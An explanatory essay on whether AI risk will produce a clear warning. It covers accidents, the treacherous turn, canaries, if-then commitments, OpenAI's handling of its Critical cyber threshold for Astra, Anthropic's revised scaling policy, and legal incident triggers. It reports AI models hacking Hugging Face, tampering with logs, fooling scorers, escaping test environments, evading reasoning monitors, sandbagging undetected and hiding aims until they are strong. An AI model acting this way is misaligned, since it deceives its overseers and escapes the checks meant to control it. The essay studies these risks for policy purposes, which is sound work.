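Asilomar may also be famous because it went well. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) calls its reputation near-mythic and says people hold it up as a model of scientists governing themselves. But Fredrickson describes years of angry public argument after the conference, with hearings, proposed laws and attempts to stop the research through the courts. The scientists had agreed among themselves, but many people outside the field did not accept the matter as settled.

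### Climate change and Covid-19

Grace chose cases in which people became concerned, so the process she describes may look more successful than it is. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a report by the European Environment Agency, dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. A general reason for such delays, according to the report, is that prevention has visible, short-term costs that fall on particular people, while the costs of inaction are more diffuse and usually come later.

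Climate change is similar. In *Climate change*, Grassl and Metz date the first scientifically credible warning about carbon dioxide to 1897. Scientists assessed the likely impacts at an international conference in Austria in 1985. Governments signed a framework treaty in 1992 and set binding targets for richer countries in the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. Willi and colleagues cite an estimate that the Montreal Protocol reduced greenhouse emissions five times as much as Kyoto's first round of targets would have if fully implemented. It could do this because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases as well as a threat to ozone.

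A warning in 1897 left plenty of time, so nobody should expect governments to have reorganised their economies in response. But the later decades show what can happen when evidence accumulates, many people speak up and the necessary action is expensive. Grace notes that different people have pointed to different "fire alarms" for climate change, including fires in California and Greta Thunberg's words. She also notes that concern has become almost compulsory on the political left but is not universal.

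Covid-19 left governments far less time to act. Chinese authorities reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency, its highest level of alarm at the time, on 30 January 2020. Many governments in Europe and the Americas waited until March to impose strict measures. If infections double every three days, a two-week delay means about 25 times as many infections, so a few weeks of hesitation can use up most of the warning time.

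The COVID-19 pandemic fits neither side of the debate well. An official alarm sounded early, but many governments did not treat it as a reason to act, as Grace's doubts about alarms would predict. The gradual exchange of impressions that she expects to prompt action was also too slow. Places with recent experience of dangerous outbreaks often did better. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS in 2003, began checking passengers from Wuhan on the day of the first report.

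### Focusing events

Political scientists call something between Yudkowsky's alarm and Grace's gradual process a "focusing event". Thomas Birkland defines it as an event that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group of people, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Such an event can push an issue up the political agenda even if people still disagree about what it means, so it has much less to achieve than Yudkowsky's alarm.

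Attention does not guarantee a new policy. John Kingdon, who popularised the term "focusing event", thought such events rarely bring an issue to prominence without help, such as an existing sense that there is a problem. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He found that an organised community of scientists and engineers could use each earthquake to argue for better policy, while there was much less of a community around hurricanes.

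This fits the history of ozone. The hole was a sudden discovery that suggested worse to come, but by then the United Nations Environment Programme had been organising to protect the atmosphere for ten years. If Farman's team had found the hole in 1973, before anyone had proposed that CFCs destroy ozone, governments would not have known what to ban. On this account, a shock can add urgency that the slow work Grace describes lacks, but that work determines whether people can use the shock well.

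### Is gradual concern fast enough?

Grace's readers raised a more basic objection. One wrote that natural fire alarms may well be rare, but that this could be very bad news. Building a way to create common knowledge takes effort, so we should not expect to find one where nobody has made that effort. The reader saw very little evidence that people coordinate well before a disaster without one, and cited Covid-19, the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters, and global warming as evidence that they don't.

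The first part of this reply is right, since societies can usually manage without alarms and still manage badly. The list of disasters is weaker. Grace claims that social pressure makes people slower and less cautious than they should be, so she can accept that it sometimes contributes to catastrophe. The list is also as selective as a list of famous successes, because people rarely remember a disaster that early caution prevented. And engineers argued against the Challenger launch the night before, but managers overruled them, so that disaster was not simply a case of people failing to share their worries.

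A better test is whether people respond before the danger arrives. Biologists took three years to go from a telephone call to a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, and governments took 13 years to go from the first warning about CFCs to a global treaty. Either response might be fast enough if dangerous AI developed over several decades after the first credible warning. If the dangerous stage lasted two or three years, even the biologists' response would barely be fast enough, and they had a much smaller group to persuade.

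Societies can do some of the work before the evidence is conclusive, as they did with the Vienna Convention. For AI, this could mean agreeing on who would have authority to order a pause and how others would check that companies had complied. Anyone who expects gradual escalation to be enough should be able to say which of these steps will happen and when, as Yudkowsky asked of people who wanted to wait for an alarm.

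In a footnote to the 2021 essay, Grace says that she is more worried about AI than most people and suspects that society will act together too late. She treats this suspicion as specific to AI and would hold it whether or not fire alarms existed.

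## The case that accidents will give warning

Accidents could speed up the slow exchange of evidence and opinion that Grace describes. On the hopeful view, AI will improve gradually, so the first systems to deceive people or break out of their test environments will be too weak to do lasting damage. People will see these failures, take the danger seriously and fix the problem before stronger systems arrive.

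*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the possibility that AI systems will seek power over people in ways that nobody intended. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues that weak systems in particular should give warning, because they are worse at predicting what people will notice and so are more likely to misbehave where people can see it. Weak systems are also easier to stop. Carlsmith would rather have such warnings early, when people can control the systems more easily and have more time to work out what went wrong.

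Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic, and will then presumably stop building systems that keep failing in the same way. Carlsmith adds that a serious incident could also lead companies to recall products and governments to pass laws or sign agreements. A frightening enough failure might even lead to worldwide bans that now seem out of the question. One of his precedents is nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back partly because of accidents. The example shows that accidents can provoke a strong response, though he thinks this one plausibly did more harm than good.

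An incident may also persuade people when arguments have not. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had long known the arguments about AI risk, but he said that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary published after the attack, describes a similar change in its author, who until then would have said it was premature to force companies to slow down.

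Altman's reaction puzzled the blogger Scott Alexander, because people who write about AI risk had predicted this kind of event for years. He concludes in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that most people won't accept that an obvious problem is coming until it arrives. He finds this partly encouraging, since it gives people a few more chances to respond. But everyone in these examples already followed the debate closely, so we can learn little from their reactions about how voters or legislators would respond.

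The evident power of AI systems might serve as a warning even without an accident. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* predicts that before the risks become huge, AI systems will be so clearly powerful and useful that it will be much easier to argue that they might be dangerous. This seems likely, but their usefulness will also make people more reluctant to give them up.

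### How much time a warning would leave

The hopeful argument depends on the time between the first serious warnings and the first systems that people could not stop. Suppose, for illustration, that AI's capabilities have to double six times between the two. People would have six years to respond if capabilities doubled once a year, but only two if they doubled three times a year. Two years is less than the biologists took to pause some recombinant DNA experiments. Carlsmith thinks the interval could be especially short if AI increasingly automates its own development. He also notes that some decisions, such as recalling a product, can be quick.

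The most important kind of warning may also come late. Carlsmith is most worried about a system that behaves well in tests while planning to seek power once people are using it. Such a system has to understand itself, the people around it and the difference between a test and real use. Early language models could not fail in this way, so their mistakes gave little warning of it. For example, Carlsmith doesn't count false statements by GPT-3, a model from 2020, as a warning shot of this kind.

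### Fixes that remove only the symptom

Even if a warning comes early, developers may correct the behaviour they saw without fixing its cause. Carlsmith gives the example of developers who train a system not to lie by penalising its lies. They can penalise only the lies they detect, so the system may learn to avoid only the lies that people would catch. If they can catch 70% of its lies, they will detect none at the end of training whether the system has stopped lying or still tells the other 30%. In the second case, training may even have taught the system which lies go undetected.

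Monitoring has a similar weakness. *openai shares some alignment problems*, a commentary from July 2026, praises OpenAI for pausing its internal use of a model to build new safeguards, but objects that a developer cannot rely for long on catching escape attempts if its models keep making them and getting better at them. Monitoring still limits the damage and produces evidence, but it does not make the models stop attempting to escape.

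Governments could make the same mistake on a larger scale. If an AI system breaks into a company's computers, legislators may require companies to improve their computer security. That would be reasonable, but it would not address why the system attacked. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 research questions from MIRI's governance team, including how the world could respond to an emergency with robust solutions instead of "shallow, local patches". Barnett and Scher suggest studying past warnings to learn which ones led to effective change.

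### Getting used to incidents

Alexander's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) argues that people will find an innocent explanation for each new incident. One of his two examples is a system that the Japanese company Sakana built to write computer science papers. When it ran out of time, it edited its own code to remove the time limit. The other is OpenAI's o1, also known as Strawberry. Testers asked it to hack into a protected file, but they had set up the test wrongly, so the file was out of reach. The model got into a part of the testers' computer that it should not have been able to use and created a new test environment that contained the file.

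Neither case is very alarming once we know the details. Sakana's system showed a language model an error message and asked for a fix, so it was unsurprising that the model responded to a time-out by removing the time limit. OpenAI's testers had asked the model to hack and had left their own computer easy to hack. But Alexander recalls that in 2010, people thought an AI would be dangerous if it lied to users, edited its own code to gain power or hacked its way out of a test. By the time he wrote, AI systems had done versions of all three, and each time it seemed boring. He concludes that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He imagines a future in which everybody knows that AI systems sometimes try to copy themselves across the internet, and people leave the problem to the computer security department.

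Alexander admits he can't say this attitude is wrong, because each innocent explanation may be correct. But people can miss how the incidents change. His Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident* lists some mitigating factors in the 2026 attack. The models were taking a cybersecurity test, OpenAI had turned off some of their usual safeguards, and the test environment may have been badly built. Much the same excuses applied to o1 in 2024, but o1 broke into its testers' own computer, while the models in 2026 broke into another company's.

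People may also dismiss an incident because it did little damage. In his post on reactions to the attack, Alexander criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for this reasoning and compares it to learning that you have cancer but feeling reassured because the first symptom is only a mild cough.

The comparison depends on AI incidents getting worse, as cancer does, which is part of what people disagree about. But Alexander's point holds without that assumption. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that AI systems will never attack anyone of their own accord, a 30% chance that they will but people will always contain them, and a 10% chance that their attacks will eventually be catastrophic. Then a mild attack occurs. This rules out the first possibility and leaves the other two in a ratio of three to one, so the chance of catastrophe rises from 10% to 25%. If a mild first attack was only half as likely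 in the catastrophic case as in the containable one, the chance still rises, to about 14%. A mild attack would be reassuring overall only if a catastrophic future would very probably have begun with something worse.

Normalisation matters most if we are relying on repeated incidents to give people several chances to respond. If each incident has a 10% chance of provoking an adequate response, independently of the others, then ten incidents have a 65% chance of provoking at least one. If people get used to incidents and the chance halves each time, that falls to 19%. Repetition could also raise the chance of a response, because people who dismissed three incidents separately might see a pattern after a fourth and become alarmed.

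### The treacherous turn

The objections so far have assumed that dangerous systems will keep misbehaving visibly. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, tells a story in which they stop. A driverless truck crashes and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the AI's bad judgment, and engineers build smarter systems that have fewer accidents. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI, and those who had predicted disaster lose credibility.

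Researchers then develop a far more general system and test it in a closed environment. Its behaviour improves as it becomes more intelligent, so they release it. Once it is strong enough to succeed, it turns against them without warning. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn.

In this story, accidents happen early and people learn from them, as in the hopeful argument, but they learn the wrong lesson. The truck and the drone failed because they were incompetent, which greater intelligence would fix. But greater intelligence doesn't stop a system from wanting the wrong things, and it may help the system hide that it wants them.

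A falling accident rate is therefore ambiguous. The invented figures below show how two very different systems could produce the same improvement.

| System | Misbehaviour per million tasks | Share that people notice | Incidents on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Later system that behaves better | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Later system that hides better | 100 | 8% | 8 |

Anyone who sees only the last column will conclude that the problem has shrunk by 90% in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, developers would have to estimate how much misbehaviour they are missing. They could plant known examples and see how many their monitors catch, but a clever system might use methods the developers had not thought to include.

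A treacherous turn can come from a system that was honest at first. Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, so it is, and a perfect lie detector would find nothing wrong. Later it realizes it could achieve its goal more fully by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. He also suggests that an AI might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that engineers think they have learned something and trust its successor more.

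Critics can fairly object that this reasoning makes good behaviour worthless as evidence, since misbehaviour shows danger and a system that behaves well may be waiting. The objection is strongest against anyone who is certain that a treacherous turn will happen. People can take the possibility seriously and still treat good behaviour as evidence of safety. It is weaker evidence when the system could have worked out what the testers wanted to see.

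A better reply is that concealment should also develop gradually. Before any system can hide its aims well, others should try to hide theirs and fail. Carlsmith expects this too, and compares these early attempts to children's lies, which adults easily see through. But he says the stage of clumsy deception could be short, or might not happen at all, because a system that understands why power would be useful may need only a little more understanding to see why it should avoid getting caught.

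### Evidence of concealment

Recent evidence suggests that AI systems have reached the clumsy stage. Some models now recognise when someone is testing them, an ability called evaluation awareness. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that training had made models act covertly much less often. The trained models also recognised tests more often, so they may have behaved better partly because they knew they were being tested.

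The models that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide what they were doing. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, they spent days looking for ways to fool the system that scored their test, and partly succeeded in tampering with the logs of their activity. An alarm at OpenAI went off only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face reported the break-in, and a separate group of the company's agents triggered it.

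This partly supports the hopeful argument, since the models tried to cover their tracks and investigators still found out what they had done. But the developer was slow to notice, even though the models had made little effort to hide from anyone except the scorer. We also can't infer from the discovered cases how common successful concealment is.

### Whether staged demonstrations can replace accidents

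Researchers can put a model in an invented situation that tempts it to misbehave, and show people the result, instead of waiting for an accident. Carlsmith expects developers to put a lot of effort into provoking misbehaviour in environments they are confident they can control. If this works, it could provide an early warning without victims, and other researchers could repeat the experiment.

The main difficulty is interpreting such tests. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, says that findings of models lying, sabotaging tasks and even blackmailing people are jarring but easy to misread. Many come from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave a model conflicting instructions, threatened to shut it down or offered it a chance to evade oversight. If a model told to solve ten maths problems disables a script that would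 shut it down before it finishes, it might be trying to preserve itself. It might also have concluded that the user cared more about finishing the problems than about the script, or that dealing with the script was part of the puzzle.

An artificial scenario that leaves the model few other options may make misbehaviour look more common than it is, while a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use. Staged demonstrations are therefore good evidence that a model is capable of some behaviour, but poor evidence of how often it would happen in real use. Evidence of capability may be enough to justify precautions, since a developer who learns that a model can blackmail people has a reason to restrict its access to private messages before anyone knows how often it would try.

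Demonstrations are probably also less persuasive than accidents. Altman already knew of such results, including those from his own company, but he felt the danger only after an attack on another company. Barnett and Scher ask how researchers could set up controlled scenarios that are convincing without being dangerous. These aims conflict because a more capable model and a more realistic setting make a demonstration more convincing, but they also make the model harder to contain, as in the attack on Hugging Face, which began as a test.

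### Why developers might carry on

Even if an incident convinced nearly everyone that current systems are unsafe, Carlsmith thinks some developers would continue, because they put the risk lower than others do or are willing to accept more of it for profit or power. He finds it plausible that people will use existing systems even when all reasonably cautious developers know that these systems may seek power in some realistic situations. The cautious developers would then face pressure to use them too. If making a system safe also makes it slower or less capable, developers who do so will lose ground to their competitors.

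He illustrates the temptation by imagining genetically engineered chimpanzees that are much smarter than people. Scientists keep the chimps in a laboratory and reward them with food for solving problems. The chimps can design vaccines, win elections and make their users rich, but they would seize power if it got them more food. Even if everyone knew this, there would be strong pressure to ask them for a vaccine during a pandemic, and politicians who refused their help would lose to those who accepted it. Catching one chimp trying to escape would not remove these reasons for using the others.

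Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where decades of clear warnings have not been enough, but he acknowledges that harm from AI may be more immediate and easier to trace to its source. This matters because a government can punish a company whose system hacks into a hospital's network much more easily than it can blame one factory for a heat wave. Liability could give developers a reason to stop using a system after an incident, even if they doubted that the incident showed any larger danger.

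Whether developers stop may depend on what they and their governments have decided beforehand. Barnett and Scher ask what a company should do if it catches its AI scheming, how the government and the rest of the world should respond, and who could shut down a capable system that had copied itself out of its developer's control. They also ask which incidents would matter to which decision-makers, since evidence that convinces some people often doesn't convince others.

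Barnett and Scher favour an eventual worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development, but their questions are also useful to people who don't. The question most relevant to the hopeful argument is how to ensure the first warning doesn't come from a system nobody can control. Incidents won't necessarily arrive in order of severity. The damage depends on where a system happens to get in as well as how capable it is, so the first widely noticed failure could be much worse than average.

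## The case that an alarm can be built in advance

A fire alarm works because someone installed a detector, decided how much smoke would set it off, and told the occupants what to do when it rang. Several writers want to build an alarm for AI in the same way, with people agreeing beforehand on what to measure, what reading is too high, and who must do what when a system reaches that level. This would answer Yudkowsky's complaint that people who want to wait never say what they are waiting for. It would also be a rule written well before an emergency, which is one of Grace's remedies for embarrassment.

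### Canaries

In 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, a noted sceptic about AI risk, wrote an article in *MIT Technology Review* about warning signs of AGI, which he called canaries after the birds that coal miners used to detect bad air. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, lists his canaries as AI systems that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Etzioni thought that passing the full test would come too late to serve as a warning.

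The list is useful because a sceptic wrote down in advance what would worry him. But AI might become very good at hacking or at AI research before anyone trusts it to drive a car or treat a patient. In that case people watching for driverless cars would get no warning.

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a more systematic way to choose what to watch. They start with an event that people want to anticipate, such as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then ask experts to do three things:

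1. List the main milestones on the way to the event.
2. Map which milestones depend on which others.
3. Pick out the milestones that many others depend on. These are the canaries.

Suppose experts list ten milestones and think seven of them require an AI that can learn from very few examples. Progress on that ability would then be a canary, but a more spectacular feat would not be if nothing else depended on it. Unlike a survey of predicted dates, a map of these dependencies also shows where experts disagree and what might change their minds.

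The method depends on the map being right. A map drawn before Deep Blue's victory might have wrongly marked chess as a canary. Cremer and Whittlestone call their method a prototype, and they want canaries to prompt public debate about what to do next. This gives people outside the industry a say, but the debate uses up some of the time the warning provided.

### If-then commitments

If-then commitments also settle the response in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer or regulator promises to require certain protections if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model's release or development if those protections are not ready.

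Karnofsky's main example of a "tripwire capability" is the ability to guide a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer of a model with this capability would have to make sure that even determined users could not get such advice, and that terrorists were very unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. A developer that couldn't do both should not release the model or even store it.

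People can accept this commitment without agreeing on how close the danger is. Someone who expects the capability soon may accept it for the protections, while someone who doubts the capability will ever arrive thinks he is agreeing to little more than some testing. But the doubter may want to renegotiate if the capability does arrive and the promise becomes hard to keep.

It is also hard to tell whether a model has reached the tripwire. In the ideal experiment, novices would try to make a weapon with the model's help, which is unacceptable. Researchers can have them do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. Most developers therefore use quick tests, such as questions about biology, which are easier than the real task. A model that fails these tests is probably safe in this respect, but passing them doesn't show whether it is dangerous. Karnofsky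 suggests leaving a buffer, so that the protections apply once tests show that a model is getting close to the tripwire.

When Karnofsky wrote, three leading companies had published policies of roughly this kind. OpenAI's original rules allowed it to continue developing a model only if the model's risk, after protections, was below "critical". Anthropic promised to pause development and release as needed to keep its safeguards ahead of its models' capabilities. Google DeepMind listed critical capabilities but would decide case by case which protections each one needed.

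### Noticing that a model has crossed the line

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how testers can miss a crossing or notice it late. It places every AI system on a single scale of danger and has four main variables:

- *y* is how dangerous the system really is.
- *y\** is the line that testers want to know about.
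- *ŷ* is the highest level of danger that the tests have revealed.
- *r* is the tests' sensitivity, meaning how readily they detect danger at each level.

The tests can miss danger but never give false positives, so *ŷ* is at most *y*. If sensitivity is *k* at every level, the chance that testers have detected a crossing is 1 − e^(−*k*(*y* − *y\**)). If sensitivity varies, the total sensitivity between the line and the system's true level replaces *k*(*y* − *y\**). Either way, detection becomes more likely as the system moves further past the line, because more of the tests can then reveal the crossing.

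The table applies the formula to sensitivities that fit some of Bova and colleagues' illustrative scenarios.

| Distance past the line | Sensitivity of 2 | Sensitivity of 0.5 | Sensitivity of 0.5, falling to 0.1 one unit past the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 86% detected | 39% | 39% |
| 2 units | 98% | 63% | 45% |
| 5 units | More than 99% | 92% | 59% |

Weak tests also make systems look safer than they are. Bova and colleagues call this underestimate "bias", and it settles at about 1/*k*, where *k* is the tests' sensitivity. The bias is about half a unit at a sensitivity of 2 and two units at a sensitivity of 0.5. If danger grows by one unit per time step, testers notice a crossing after an average of 0.5 steps with the more sensitive tests and 1.5 steps with the less sensitive ones. These averages exclude crossings that testers never notice.

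If evaluators run out of money or ideas for harder tests, they miss 41% of crossings even when the system is five units past the line (last column of the table). If they had also placed the line beyond the point where testing becomes weak, they would miss more than 80%. But if they test only for the most extreme dangers, a system can approach the line without anyone noticing. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing resources between tests near the current estimate of AI's abilities and tests for more severe dangers.

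All these numbers are invented, and real dangers do not fall on one scale. More generally, a low reading might mean either that the system is safe or that the tests are poor. Bova and colleagues also list reasons to expect testing to get worse as the danger grows. Competition draws money away from testing, and systems may have incentives to underperform. Testers working to a deadline may also dismiss the first warnings as false positives, so the company would treat the system as safe even though the tests had worked.

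### How early the line has to be

A warning line set at the dangerous level leaves no time to prepare. Suppose a capability doubles every four months and people need 12 months to prepare. The capability will double three times in those 12 months, an eightfold increase, so the line must be set at one-eighth of the dangerous level.

Testing takes time too. If testers need three months to discover that a system has crossed the line, 15 months pass between the crossing and the end of the preparations. The capability grows by a factor of 2^(15/4), or about 13, in that time, so the line must be set at about one-thirteenth of the dangerous level. In general, the line must be below the dangerous level by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the total delay divided by the doubling time.

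| Capability doubles every | Growth during a 12-month response | Growth with 3 more months for testing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 times | 13 times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 4.4 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 2.4 times |

If AI becomes dangerous once it can carry out attacks that would take a skilled hacker 80 hours, and that length doubles every four months, then preparations that take a year must begin when AI can manage attacks of about ten hours. They must begin at about six hours if testing takes three months. A small forecasting error can also make the preparations late. If testers notice the ten-hour mark immediately but the length doubles every three months, AI reaches 80 hours after nine months, three months before the preparations are finished.

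A line set at one-eighth of a dangerous ability gives an early signal, but not necessarily a convincing one. An AI that reaches it may have done nothing alarming, and a company that has to delay a product as a result will be tempted to say that the line is too low. The calculation also needs a measure on which "one-eighth" means something. The length of the tasks an AI can complete can work, but a test score that stops at 100% can't. Nor does the calculation work for an ability that is harmless until the last piece is in place.

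### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

The release of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra is the clearest test so far of an alarm built in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced its original rules, has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them, all without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

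The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified safeguard and security standards for that level. OpenAI had therefore defined the threshold without deciding what it would have to do to continue past it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new rules, criticized the company for not having worked out its response to Critical capabilities. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another commentary, interpreted the Critical level in the original rules to mean that OpenAI should stop training the model and ideally go back to an earlier version.

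On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that many training and testing jobs were still paused and that the largest planned training run was on hold. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered.

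OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's restrictions and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI released Astra two days later, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

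The threshold worked as a detector. OpenAI acted as soon as it could no longer rule out the danger, as Karnofsky's buffer requires, and it told the public within a day. It also accepted delays and extra expense. But it did not halt all development of Astra. In August, it let work that met the stricter requirements continue while it was still defining and introducing some of the new security measures.

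Whether this broke the rule depends on when the threshold applied and when OpenAI had specified adequate standards. The company did not declare that the level had been reached until 1 September, when it also said that its safeguards were sufficient for release. On a literal reading, the rule may therefore never have required a halt. Even if OpenAI followed the rule, it had a weakness, because the company could end its obligation to stop by writing the missing standards itself. OpenAI also ran the tests and judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

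OpenAI argued that it had reduced the risk sufficiently and that capable models can help defenders find flaws before attackers do. It had some evidence for the first claim. In tests with prompts designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in simulations where they could try to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

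OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the release, also reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it could underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. Even so, monitoring written reasoning, one of the main protections for a Critical model such as Astra, had become less reliable.

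Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the restrictions might also slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. As with other false alarms, if these interruptions are too frequent, OpenAI will find the restrictions harder to keep in place.

Only 27 days passed between the first announcement and the release. An earlier threshold had given more notice. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, about six months before it said that Astra might be Critical, and it strengthened its safeguards against misuse with each release in between. But it introduced many of its stricter controls on training and internal testing only after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. Astra was not involved in that attack, which makes it difficult to say how much OpenAI would have done in response to the threshold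 alone.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI has good reason to do this, since it now knows much more about such models than it did when it wrote the rules. But it will be setting the next threshold when it already has a model past the last one and has a commercial interest in where the new one is set.

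### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, each with its own list of safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment before Anthropic's models had reached the higher levels.

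One of the earlier lines had worked fairly well. In explaining its new policy, Anthropic (2026) says it developed better ways of blocking dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons because its models might reach the third level. It activated the safeguards for that level in May 2025 and found the burden reasonable. When it was unsure whether a model had crossed a line, it introduced the safeguards as a precaution.

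Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a line would produce evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. This mostly did not happen, mainly, the company says, because its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not strong enough to prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

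Anthropic's two other reasons were that governments had moved slowly and had come to put competitiveness and growth first, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for the higher levels. It cites a RAND report which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company blamed both "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

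The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Karnofsky advocated the change and now thinks the strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will publish nonbinding safety goals, along with a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts will review the reports in some circumstances.

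Anthropic's reasons are plausible, but they count against thresholds in different ways. Ambiguous tests kept it from convincing others, but it could still act on its own by following a rule of taking precautions whenever it was unsure. A threshold can thus trigger action inside one company without creating the common knowledge that Yudkowsky thought was missing. Competition is a different problem, because a company may know exactly where the threshold is and still think that stopping alone would achieve little.

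Neither company simply ignored its alarm, but OpenAI worked out much of its response after the threshold was in sight, and Anthropic openly withdrew a promise before it became too hard to keep. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July. A policy for a fast-changing technology needs revision, but people outside a company can't rely on an alarm if they don't know whether it will mean the same thing next year.

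*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, proposes that companies act as if they had written their commitments years ago. Its example is an imagined rule from 2020 that would pause AI development if models appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their developers' aims. The post argues that AI models have now met, or nearly met, all of its conditions, so companies should pause. This is a useful check on whether people have raised their threshold for alarm as AI approached it. But nobody agreed to that rule, and it is easy to invent a past commitment that supports what one already believes. People in 2020 might also have been wrong about which behaviour was dangerous.

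### Triggers in law

Companies can't rewrite a law as they can their own policies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. A voluntary code that helps companies comply with the European Union's AI Act allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

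These deadlines start only once something counts as an incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that most triggers in the AI Act and SB 53 require harm to have happened first. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer might know at once that someone had stolen its weights but never learn what the thief did with them. Gomez and colleagues found one trigger in SB 53 that clearly works without confirmed harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls. Under the AI Act, infringements of fundamental rights are a partial exception to the harm requirement.

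A rule that takes effect only after harm occurs can help prevent only later disasters. Public health has a better approach, which requires countries to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues borrowed this idea for a set of AI criteria, which call for immediate escalation if an AI helps someone with a weapon of mass destruction, if someone steals a model's weights, or if a developer loses control of a model.

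They applied their criteria to ten incidents. Five called for international coordination, two for a lesser alert, and three for no international response. They also identified other weaknesses in existing rules:

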